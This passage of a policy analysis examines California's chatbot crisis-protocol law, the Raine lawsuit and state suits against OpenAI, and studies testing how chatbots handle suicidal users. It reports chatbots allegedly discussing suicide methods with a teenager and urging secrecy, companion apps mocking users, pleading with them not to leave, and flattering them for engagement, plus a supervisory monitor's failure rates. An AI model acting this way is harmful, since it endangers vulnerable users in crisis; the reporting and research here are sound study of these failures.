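Two operators can report the same number of referrals even when one misses far more users in crisis than the other. Suppose each has 10,000 users who express suicidal thoughts during the year, sends no user more than one notice, and reports 12,000 referrals. The first recognises 9,000 of the users in crisis and sends 3,000 notices by mistake, while the second recognises 4,000 and sends 8,000 by mistake. The second operator has missed 6,000 people, six times as many as the first.

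Operators will also count different things. It is unclear whether a banner that Anthropic shows to a novelist would count as a referral, because the act refers to users who express suicidal thoughts themselves. CHAI's narrower trigger would tend to produce a lower number even if the two companies had identical users. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that works with AI companies, warns that chatbots detect, evaluate and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways. The act makes comparison harder by limiting each report to the listed items, which don't include the number of users or conversations, so nobody can calculate a referral rate from the reports alone.

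The law gives operators reasons both to lower and to raise the number of crisis referrals they report. A company might narrow its criteria for a referral because a newspaper could present a large count as evidence of a dangerous product. But it might also refer users at any hint of distress, since an unnecessary referral does the company almost no harm and could prevent a lawsuit over a missed one. If people see hotline numbers whenever they mention a bad day, some may start to ignore them.

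The legislature dropped a count of how often a chatbot itself raised suicide, which would have measured the product's behaviour more directly. But crisis counsellors often ask people whether they are thinking about suicide, and a chatbot that did the same would have made its operator's figure look worse. An auditor could have told a careful question from encouragement by reading a sample of transcripts, so the measure depended on the audits, which the legislature also removed.

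The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) noted in April that the bill didn't specify what the state should do with the reports. The final law only requires the Office of Suicide Prevention to post the data. The office is part of the California Department of Public Health (2025), which plans to review the submissions and make further policy recommendations. The department told legislators it could collect and publish the data with its existing staff. If an operator's referrals doubled, the department could ask why, but SB 243 doesn't require the operator to answer.

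## ChatGPT's safety systems and the lawsuits against OpenAI

OpenAI had written rules on suicide, software to detect it, and a testing process for new models well before California required a crisis protocol. Its history gives some idea of what a safety process achieves when the company designs it and nobody outside checks it. Much of the public detail comes from the lawsuit over the April 2025 death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, in which the two sides have opposite reasons to be selective.

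### What OpenAI's software allegedly flagged

Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his conversations in real time and flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. By their account, the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They also allege that ChatGPT's memory held his age and that by March he was using it for nearly four hours a day.

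According to the Raines, OpenAI never stopped any of these conversations, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son and discouraged him from letting his family find out. They also allege that OpenAI's software assigned a self-harm risk of 0% to a photograph he sent on the day he died. By their account, OpenAI failed to act on warnings and also missed an obvious one.

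These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes them. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively (OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025)). It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

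The two sides' figures are compatible. ChatGPT could have referred Adam to help 100 times and still have answered most of the 377 flagged messages without a referral. In Fortune's (2025) summary of the family's account, the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. The Raines also say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but that count presumably includes messages urging him to get help. The dispute is about what else the chatbot told him and whether a different response would have saved him.

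A simple referral rule would not cover those other replies. The relevant part of SB 243 requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide content.

OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing", as quoted by PC Gamer. The misuse argument seems weak as a defence of the safety process, because a company that detects hundreds of apparent breaches of a ban and lets the conversations continue is not enforcing the ban. Product liability law also generally expects manufacturers to anticipate foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI had built software to look for conversations about self-harm.

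### The rules and tests behind GPT-4o

Adam was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The Raines allege that OpenAI weakened its written rules on suicide twice, just before that release and two months before his death. From 2022, OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT to refuse to engage with self-harm content. In May 2024, it instructed ChatGPT to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and not to quit the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care in risky situations.

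The family attributes these changes to a desire for engagement. Another possible reason is that a flat refusal can leave a distressed person feeling rejected, and a good counsellor wouldn't end the conversation either. But a chatbot that keeps talking has to stay safe for the whole conversation, which is much harder to test than a refusal.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI rushed the testing, citing reports that it compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch a day before a Google event. One employee reportedly said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had a formal framework for evaluating catastrophic risks at the time, and several employees were reportedly dismayed at how the company treated it. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI put a launch date ahead of a voluntary process that no outside body enforced.

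The tests may also have measured the wrong thing. GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test made up of single questions. When OpenAI later tested it on conversations with several turns, the score fell to 73.5%, according to figures the Raines take from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5, the model's successor. The later tests may have been harder in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

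On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules many messages later.

Long conversations are riskier even if the chatbot's safeguards don't degrade along the way. If each reply to a user in crisis has a 1% chance of being harmful, whatever came before, a user who receives 100 such replies has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful one. A legislature that sets a behaviour standard would therefore have to say whether it applies to each reply or to the whole conversation.

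### OpenAI's figures on suicidal users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could shift the figure considerably.

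That low percentage makes intervention difficult. Software that caught all 1.2 million of these users but also wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 8 million people by mistake, so only about 13% of the people it flagged would be in crisis. Showing all of them a hotline number would do little harm. Ending their conversations or calling their parents would be a much bigger step, which may partly explain why a company would act on only some of the cases it detects. The risk of false alarms doesn't explain inaction when the software flags the same user hundreds of times over several months, because repeated flags are much stronger evidence than one.

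After the suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, including safety notifications to parents, and updated GPT-5's responses to distress in October. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. OpenAI also planned to let adults name a trusted contact who would be notified if the user might need support. In August 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections.

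The October 2025 update came with the most informative measurements:

| OpenAI's measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard test conversations about suicide and self-harm, graded automatically | 91% met OpenAI's standard, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5 |
| Answers to hard conversations, graded by clinicians | 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
| Replies in actual use | An estimated 65% fewer failed to comply fully |
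| Hard, long conversations | Over 95% reliability |

The improvement is probably real, since clinicians and automated grading both found it. But OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and published the results. Its clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable, so any score depends partly on who grades the answers. The figures also cover only ChatGPT's replies, so they do not show whether fewer users came to harm.

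OpenAI has published much less about what its other changes achieved. In February it reported "encouraging engagement from families" with parental controls, but didn't say how many families use them or how often a notification reached a parent in time. In October 2026, Common Sense Media found that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens didn't work as intended, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

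### Liability and the Character.AI cases

Courts examine a safety process only after it has allegedly failed. The Raines bring product claims under both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, they can win by proving that ChatGPT had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning, even if OpenAI was careful. Under negligence, they have to show that OpenAI didn't take reasonable care. They also sue for wrongful death and under California's unfair competition law. For the claims over their son's death, they have to show that the defect or carelessness contributed to it, which OpenAI denies.

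Oregon is seeking $2.035 billion from OpenAI. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, *M* is the payoff from carrying out a plan. If OpenAI saw a 5% chance of having to pay Oregon the full amount, a safety measure that removed the risk would add about $100 million to *M*. The lawsuit gives OpenAI less incentive to act if the company doubts that any plaintiff can prove causation, or expects the case to take years.

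The Character.AI cases removed one possible obstacle for plaintiffs but left causation undecided. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims by Sewell Setzer's mother to proceed. The judge declined to dismiss them on First Amendment grounds because she wasn't prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

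The Setzer and Montoya families settled in January 2026, so no jury heard their evidence. The terms are confidential, so other operators can't see what the failures cost. The Florida ruling was a trial court's preliminary decision, which other courts are free to reject.

Character.AI nevertheless made a larger change than SB 243 would have required, since an operator can keep a protocol without giving up any part of its product. In November 2025, while the suits were pending, the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. The change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone, because federal regulators were also investigating the company and senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors.

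Kentucky then sued Character.AI in the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI became the states' main target later in the year.

### The states' case against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 on ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability. The complaint cites Adam's death as evidence of the danger to minors (ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). A coalition of state attorneys general was also investigating the company that month (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

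On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight suits against OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states used the same outside counsel and much of the same text. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Texas has also sued (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), and Oregon followed in November, according to the state's announcement (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*).

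The eight states mainly argue that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise. They cite its statements about safety testing, the age rating it claimed for its app, and its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make users dependent on it by flattering them and imitating human feeling, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

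This approach avoids the hardest part of the Raines' case, which is proving causation. State consumer protection laws generally let an attorney general seek penalties for a misleading claim without proving that it caused a particular death. The states could therefore win if OpenAI advertised safeguards that it knew were unreliable in long conversations.

It also lets Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon act before their companion laws take effect in 2027. Carolino (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* that Nebraska relies instead on two consumer protection statutes and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act.

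The eight states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT and strengthen its protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some demands go well beyond companionship, including restrictions on self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

Some of the rhetoric overstates the evidence. West Virginia's attorney general said that ChatGPT has "no guardrails for conversations about suicides", though even the Raines accept that it sometimes offered crisis resources. The states may also be suing over an older product, as AsiaOne noted that all the allegations could concern events before ChatGPT for Teens came out in August. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

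OpenAI responded that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for things like learning and productivity (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Both figures may be right without addressing the complaint, because a small group of teenagers could still, like Adam, spend hours a day on it.

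If OpenAI settles, the terms could be more specific than any state law on crisis protocols. Meta settled with nearly every state in August 2026 for $18 billion and agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Such a settlement works like a set of prescriptive rules, but only for one company, and OpenAI says it wants policies that apply to the whole industry.

### Whether a written protocol helps in court

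A protocol can help an operator defend against a negligence claim. If the operator can show that it studied the danger, followed expert advice, tested its safeguards and fixed what failed, a jury may decide that it took reasonable care even though someone died. The protocol is less useful against a strict liability claim, which depends on whether the product was defective rather than on how much care the company took.

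The same documents can also show that the company knew about the danger and did less than it had decided was necessary. The Raines, for example, cite earlier, stricter versions of OpenAI's guidelines to argue that the company knew how to be safer. The 377 flags are damaging for a similar reason, and an operator with no detection software would have no such record.

Michael Lines, another plaintiff suing OpenAI in California, adds a claim of "negligent undertaking" (Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026)). Generally, someone who takes on the job of protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly, for example if people relied on the protection. This could give a chatbot company a reason not to promise any safeguards. A law that requires every operator to have a crisis protocol removes that option, which is an advantage of process rules regardless of how good the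 protocols are.

SB 243 requires operators to publish their protocols, which lets an attorney general compare an operator's claims with what its chatbot does. If an operator promises that its chatbot will interrupt dangerous conversations and the chatbot rarely does, the state may have a deception case. But a vague protocol is hard to prove false, so unless the law specifies what a protocol must contain, operators' lawyers have a reason to remove the details that would help outsiders check it.

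California's evidence rules reduce another disincentive to improving safety, because a plaintiff generally can't use improvements made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent. But the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this protection doesn't extend to strict liability, so OpenAI's later changes to ChatGPT might still be admissible on the Raines' design claims.

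In a lawsuit, a safety protocol probably helps an operator that followed it and hurts one that didn't. Liability is therefore a useful supplement to process rules, because it makes it riskier to adopt a protocol and then ignore it. But liability depends on plaintiffs obtaining the company's internal records, and most users' families will never have a chat history like the one the Raines started with, which pointed to OpenAI's failures.

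### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand internal records without waiting for an injured user to sue. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. It asked how they test for harm before and after release, how they make money from engagement, and how they enforce their age limits.

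The FTC issued these orders under its power to study an industry, so they are not accusations of lawbreaking and do not require any company to change its product. They could still address the main weakness in OpenAI's published figures, that OpenAI chose what to measure and report. With answers from seven companies, the FTC can compare what operators knew and open investigations of individual companies based on what it learns. Whether operators run better tests as a result depends on whether they expect such investigations.

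### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could override the states' AI laws, but it has not done so. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025. A proposed Senate compromise would have shortened it to five years and exempted child safety laws that did not put an undue or disproportionate burden on AI systems. The compromise collapsed, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

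President Trump tried another approach in December 2025, issuing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a legislative proposal to override state laws that conflict with federal policy, except for child safety protections. The order doesn't exempt those protections from the task force's challenges, but it can't override a state law by itself.

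An exemption for child safety would also protect only part of the companion laws. Most of them require crisis protocols for users of all ages, and Jonathan Gavalas was 36 when he died. States might keep their limits on sexual content for minors but lose their requirement that companies respond to suicidal adults.

The lawsuits against OpenAI are less vulnerable to being overridden by Congress than the new chatbot statutes are, because the suits rest mostly on consumer protection laws that apply to every business. EPIC, a privacy group, said of Florida's case: "No law has an AI exemption." Congress could create one, but it would have to override much more than the chatbot statutes. When Kansas sued in October 2026, its attorney general, Kris Kobach, cited Congress's long deliberation over AI as a reason for states not to wait.

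## Independent tests of how chatbots respond to users in crisis

SB 243 doesn't require operators to publish how often their protocols fail, so most of what outsiders know comes from researchers who pose as users. They script the user's side of a conversation or have an AI model improvise it, then usually have another AI model grade the chatbot's replies. In tests from 2026, general assistants almost always recommended outside help when a user first mentioned suicide. They did much worse when the user refused that help or revealed distress gradually, and companion apps did worse than most general assistants.

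### The first referral and what follows it

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested 17 general chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Each of the 2,550 conversations opened with a disclosure that clinicians had adapted from a standard suicide-risk scale. The disclosures ranged from a wish never to wake up to an intention to act. The chatbots referred the user to outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. Nearly all the first referrals named a specific service, such as a crisis line.

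The simulated user then declined, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", and repeated the refusal up to ten times as long as the chatbot kept recommending help. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. The average number of refusals that a chatbot answered by recommending help again ranged from 0.01 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

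People in a real crisis often refuse help. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that only a minority of people who see a crisis line while searching online about suicide call it. A chatbot that gives the number once and then drops the subject may satisfy a referral law without getting many people to a counsellor.

Repeating the number may not be better care. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models seldom repeated the referral after a refusal but asked about safety in nearly every reply. Suicide-prevention training recommends asking what is stopping the person from getting help, but hardly any chatbot did this. The question appeared in 2% of the replies that urged the user to seek help. Nobody has tested which approach leads more people to accept help.

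In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, looked more closely at the quality of the replies. They tested 25 models on 718 conversations, nearly all with one or three user messages. Clinicians wrote the user messages and settled on a weighted list of things a good reply should do in each conversation. Three AI models graded the final reply by majority vote. The median model earned 71.4% of the available marks, and the clinicians' own reference replies earned 98.7%.

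In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinicians had specified for connecting the user to help. Most of those conversations still offered some route to a person, and only 5.5% offered none at any point. The models did well at avoiding harmful content (median score 94.5%) but much worse at calming the situation (median 46%). A test that checks only for dangerous replies would therefore miss most of the shortfall.

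### Companion apps compared with general assistants

Nepal and Rein's teams tested AI models without the consumer apps built around them. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested the products the public uses. Most of the team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, and the team needed no cooperation from the operators. They compared four general assistants with Character.AI and Replika, an app built around a single customisable AI friend or partner. On Character.AI they tried three characters: a friend, a therapist and a bully.

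An AI model played six users, from a 13-year-old girl to an elderly widow. Each appeared at two stages of crisis, first with suicidal thoughts but no plan, and then with an explicit plan. The team kept ten conversations of 20 turns for every combination, 960 in all. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded each reply and could flag it for one or more of nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as shaming the user, playing down the risk or encouraging the plan.

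The companion apps averaged 15.1 flags per conversation and the general assistants 5.0, but the assistants varied widely. GPT-5.4 gave five or more flags to 10% of the conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, 17% with GPT-5.5, 36% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83% with Grok 4.3. The figure was between 77% and 93% for Replika and the three Character.AI characters, and the therapist character was the worst of these.

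For crisis protocols, the most relevant result is how often the products referred users to help:

| Stage of crisis | Companion apps | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, no plan | 5.4% of conversations | 82.9% of conversations |
| Explicit plan | 17.9% of conversations | 96.7% of conversations |

In one conversation, the widow said she was about to act on her plan, and Replika answered as if wishing her a good night's sleep.

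Better detection would not fix all of these problems, because an operator could have accurate detection software and still run a chatbot that makes things worse. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but still produced about as many flags as Replika. Character.AI's therapist chatbot mocked a suicidal man for his drinking in a conversation that GPT-5.4 scored as recognising the risk.

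The flag counts depend on some debatable definitions. At the planning stage, companion apps were most often flagged for taking the place of professional care, and two of the six experts who reviewed the definitions disagreed with that one. Liao and colleagues later revised the definitions, but the experts never graded the conversations. Without the professional-care flags, companion apps would still have more than three times as many flags at the planning stage as general assistants.

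In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika on a wider range of problems. An AI model played nine users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, eating disorders or the resentments of the "incel" community. Companion apps often behave differently on a new account, so each simulated user first had 40 rounds of ordinary conversation with Replika. The sensitive scenarios that followed lasted up to 15 turns each.

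The study collected 1,674 exchanges, and an AI model classified 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful. The rate reached 62.5% in one kind of eating-disorder scenario and 31.2% when the incel user described violent fantasies. These rates can't be compared with the Singapore figures for Replika because the two teams defined harm differently and simulated different people.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes Mpathic's tests of general-purpose models. The tests included 300 suicide role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians, and a separate set on eating disorders. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk well, but they were more likely to miss an eating disorder when the user presented it as dieting, discipline or fitness.

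### Distress that builds slowly

Many people never state their distress outright. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether the way signs of distress appear in a conversation affects how assistants respond. They worked with three mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each, the user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or cooking with what is in the cupboard.

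Each scenario contained five signs of trouble. In the depression scenarios, for example, the user mentioned poor sleep, little appetite, low motivation, difficulty concentrating and withdrawing from other people. In some conversations, the user mentioned all five signs in the 21st message. In others, the user mentioned one sign every five messages, ending with the 21st. The user's other messages were the same in both versions.

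Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot ought to respond in each scenario. Their answers ranged from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside and dealing with the user's safety first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the replies to the 21st message. Across more than 7,400 conversations, including some with no signs of distress for comparison, six models met the support workers' standard this often:

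| Model | All five signs in one message | Signs spread over the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the signs were spread out. GPT-5.5 still suggested some kind of support in 71% of those conversations, but its suggestions were nearly always weaker than the support workers wanted.

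These results help explain why single-message tests overstate safety. The researcher who writes the message has already done the hardest part, connecting several small remarks that together suggest a crisis. The test also ends before the user can refuse help and before the conversation is long enough for safeguards to weaken, as OpenAI has acknowledged they can.

Part of the fall from 59% to 3% may come from the scoring, though scoring seems unlikely to explain all of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each reply using only that reply and the message before it, so a chatbot that had suggested seeing a doctor ten messages earlier got no credit. Looking only at the final reply also made a difference in *DistressBench*. Among conversations where a model recognised the crisis but missed a step, 18% had no route to help in the final reply, but only 5.5% had none anywhere.

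Chatbots can mishandle indirect statements even in a single message. Peart and colleagues cite a test in which the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

The laws in California and New York apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Poor sleep and a lost appetite don't count as either, so an operator whose chatbot did as badly as GPT-5.5 in the depression scenarios could still comply with both laws. A broader duty would be hard to write because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* points out, there is little consensus on which signals best predict suicide risk. Many people who sleep badly are not in danger, and the support workers wanted only a gentle suggestion of support in the mildest depression scenario.

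Researchers know even less about conversations longer than these. Rein and colleagues published 20 transcripts, each of roughly 40 exchanges, in which testers tried to make one of Google's smaller models fail. The researchers found violations in 18, most often flattery or agreement meant to keep the user engaged, and signs of emotional dependency in ten. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter such failures. The transcripts are also short compared with months of companion app use, since 40 exchanges may be only one evening's conversation.

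### Features that keep users coming back

For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues examined the design of five popular companion apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script on each app, signing up, exploring the free version, paying for a subscription and cancelling it. After the first round, two researchers independently annotated the recordings of each app. The researchers did not simulate a crisis, so the study can't show whether the apps would refer a user in crisis to help.

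The team recorded 276 "dark patterns", meaning designs that put the company's interests ahead of the user's. These ranged from serious manipulation to minor annoyances, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". Many were meant to get users to pay.

Some of the apps encouraged attachment. Three assign levels to the user's "relationship" with a character, and some of them unlock more intimacy at higher levels. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day. When the researchers told Nomi they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, the reply included "Wait, please don't go!"

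SB 243 as passed restricts none of these features. The walk-throughs were too short to show how the features affect someone who uses an app for a year, but they do show that operators had designed the apps to encourage attachment, and a crisis protocol does not change that design.

All five apps' terms of service also implied that users are responsible for their own safety. An operator can publish such terms alongside a protocol that promises to look after users in crisis.

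### Software that supervises the chatbot

Operators could use a second AI model to detect unhealthy attachment. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) built one such system, SHIELD, in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*. SHIELD reads the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and adds a warning if the reply encourages over-attachment, crosses boundaries, takes part in abusive role play, manipulates the user into staying, or discourages human relationships. It is not designed to detect suicidal users.

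The team sent 100 prompts to each of five models and collected 498 usable exchanges, each consisting of one message and one reply. A psychotherapist on the team judged 64 of them inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of those 64, a sensitivity of 59.4%, and wrongly flagged 22 of 433 acceptable exchanges, a false-alarm rate of 5.1%.

SHIELD's warnings would probably be wrong more often in everyday use than in the test. Many of the test prompts were attempts to provoke a bad reply, and about 13% of the exchanges were inappropriate. If 1% of ordinary exchanges were inappropriate, SHIELD would raise eight or nine false alarms for every correct warning.

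The results also depended heavily on the set-up. When the team gave SHIELD only the names of the five risks, without explanations, its sensitivity fell to 29.7%. When they ran it on Llama Guard 4, a model built for safety filtering, it caught nothing. Two operators could therefore both truthfully write in their protocols that a supervisory model checks every reply, even though one operator's model might be useless.

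Ben-Zion and colleagues suggest that regulators could set a performance threshold, such as requiring a safeguard to halve the rate of inappropriate replies while leaving 90% of appropriate ones alone. SHIELD would have met that threshold in this test while missing 26 of the 64 inappropriate replies. The calculation also treats every flagged reply as fixed, although no real user read the warnings. Because SHIELD assessed one exchange at a time, the test can't show whether it would detect dependence that grows over weeks.

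### How far to trust simulated users and AI graders

Scripted users allow a fair comparison because every chatbot receives the same messages, but they can't react to the replies. In the Oxford study by Peart and colleagues, a chatbot that stopped to ask whether the user was all right would get another question about dinner. Nepal's simulated user refused help in the same words every time, whereas a real person might explain, hesitate or change her mind.

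An AI model improvising as the user can react to the chatbot's replies, but it may not behave much like a suicidal person. Juneja and Lomidze chose Gemini 2.5 Flash for the role partly because its safety training would not make it break character.

Neither kind of simulated user has a real bond with the chatbot. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, studied long companion conversations with vulnerable users. Their exploratory comparisons suggest that the same platform responds differently depending on a user's psychological risks and attachment to the companion. If so, tests on new accounts may poorly represent the responses that the most dependent users receive.

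AI grading seems to be a smaller problem where researchers have checked it carefully. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the AI graders in *DistressBench* scored 0.73 against individual clinicians, while the clinicians scored 0.64 against one another. Part of the graders' advantage comes from combining three verdicts, which reduces the effect of individual errors. Other checks were more limited, with one researcher reviewing 100 of the 41,450 replies in Nepal's study and one reviewing 80 in Peart's.

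A grading model might also favour its own company's models. An Anthropic model graded the Oxford test, in which Anthropic's models did best. But Claude Sonnet 5 also had the fewest flags in the Singapore test, which an OpenAI model graded, so favouritism probably doesn't explain its whole lead.

What a test measures can matter more than which grader it uses. Anthropic's models led both of those tests but were among the least persistent in repeating a referral after the user refused. The products would rank very differently under a law that required repeated referrals than under one that required chatbots to notice gradual distress.

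These results also go out of date quickly. Peart and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 in June and July, and by September Nepal and colleagues were testing its successor. Liao and colleagues note that companion apps change without public version numbers, so another team may be unable to retest the same product. A newer version isn't necessarily safer. Nepal's team compared five pairs of consecutive versions, and in every pair the newer one gave up sooner after a refusal.

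The studies by Nepal and Peart tested the models through a developer interface, without the instructions and filters that a consumer app may add. The public versions of ChatGPT and Gemini could do better or worse.

### Whether the laws have changed chatbots' behaviour

No published study appears to have compared chatbots' replies before and after SB 243 or New York's 2025 protocol law took effect, or in places with and without such a law. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) noted that it was unclear how effective California's safeguards would be, or how effective they had to be to comply. Both questions remain open at the end of 2026.

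The near-perfect referral rate in Nepal's study is weak evidence that the laws work. The researchers added no instructions about suicide, so the referrals came from the models themselves rather than an operator's protocol. Leading developers' models already referred suicidal users to help before SB 243 passed, so the requirement may have changed little for general assistants.

Companion apps had much more room to improve. The Singapore test found that in mid-2026, months after SB 243 took effect, they rarely referred simulated users to help. This doesn't show that Character.AI or Replika broke the law, because the simulated users were Singaporean and an operator might show referral notices only where the law requires them. The test also graded only the chatbots' replies, so it could have missed a hotline banner elsewhere on the screen. But if the figures are roughly right, these operators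 had not made referrals a routine part of the conversation for all their users.

Even a study with good data from before and after January 2026 would have trouble isolating the effect of SB 243, because the models were changing at the same time. Peart and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Opus 4.5 in 86%. An improvement that large between versions could easily hide the effect of a law or be mistaken for one. California's referral counts won't help much, because they begin with 2026 and can't be compared with earlier years.

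Researchers will have a better opportunity in the coming year, because nine of the laws that Tobey and colleagues list have yet to take effect. They could hold the same conversations with chatbots from accounts in Oregon and in a state without such a law, before and after Oregon's law takes effect, much as Bennear compared factories across states. They would have to use the consumer apps, since an operator's state-specific safeguards might not apply to a model reached through the developer interface.

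The comparison could still miss a real effect, because a chatbot operator may find it simpler to adopt one protocol for the whole country. If Oregon's law led an operator to improve its chatbot everywhere, users in both states would benefit and the researchers would find no difference between the states. A factory in Massachusetts, by contrast, can change its practices without changing those of a factory in another state.

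## Rules that spell out the protocol in Colorado and China

Colorado's chatbot law, HB 26-1263, is about as vague as California's SB 243, but Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser has proposed rules that define many of its terms. Governor Jared Polis signed the law on May 29, 2026, and operators must comply from January 1, 2027. The law didn't require Weiser to write rules, but according to his *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, he thought they would clarify operators' duties, including what belongs in their annual reports.

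### What the Colorado law leaves open

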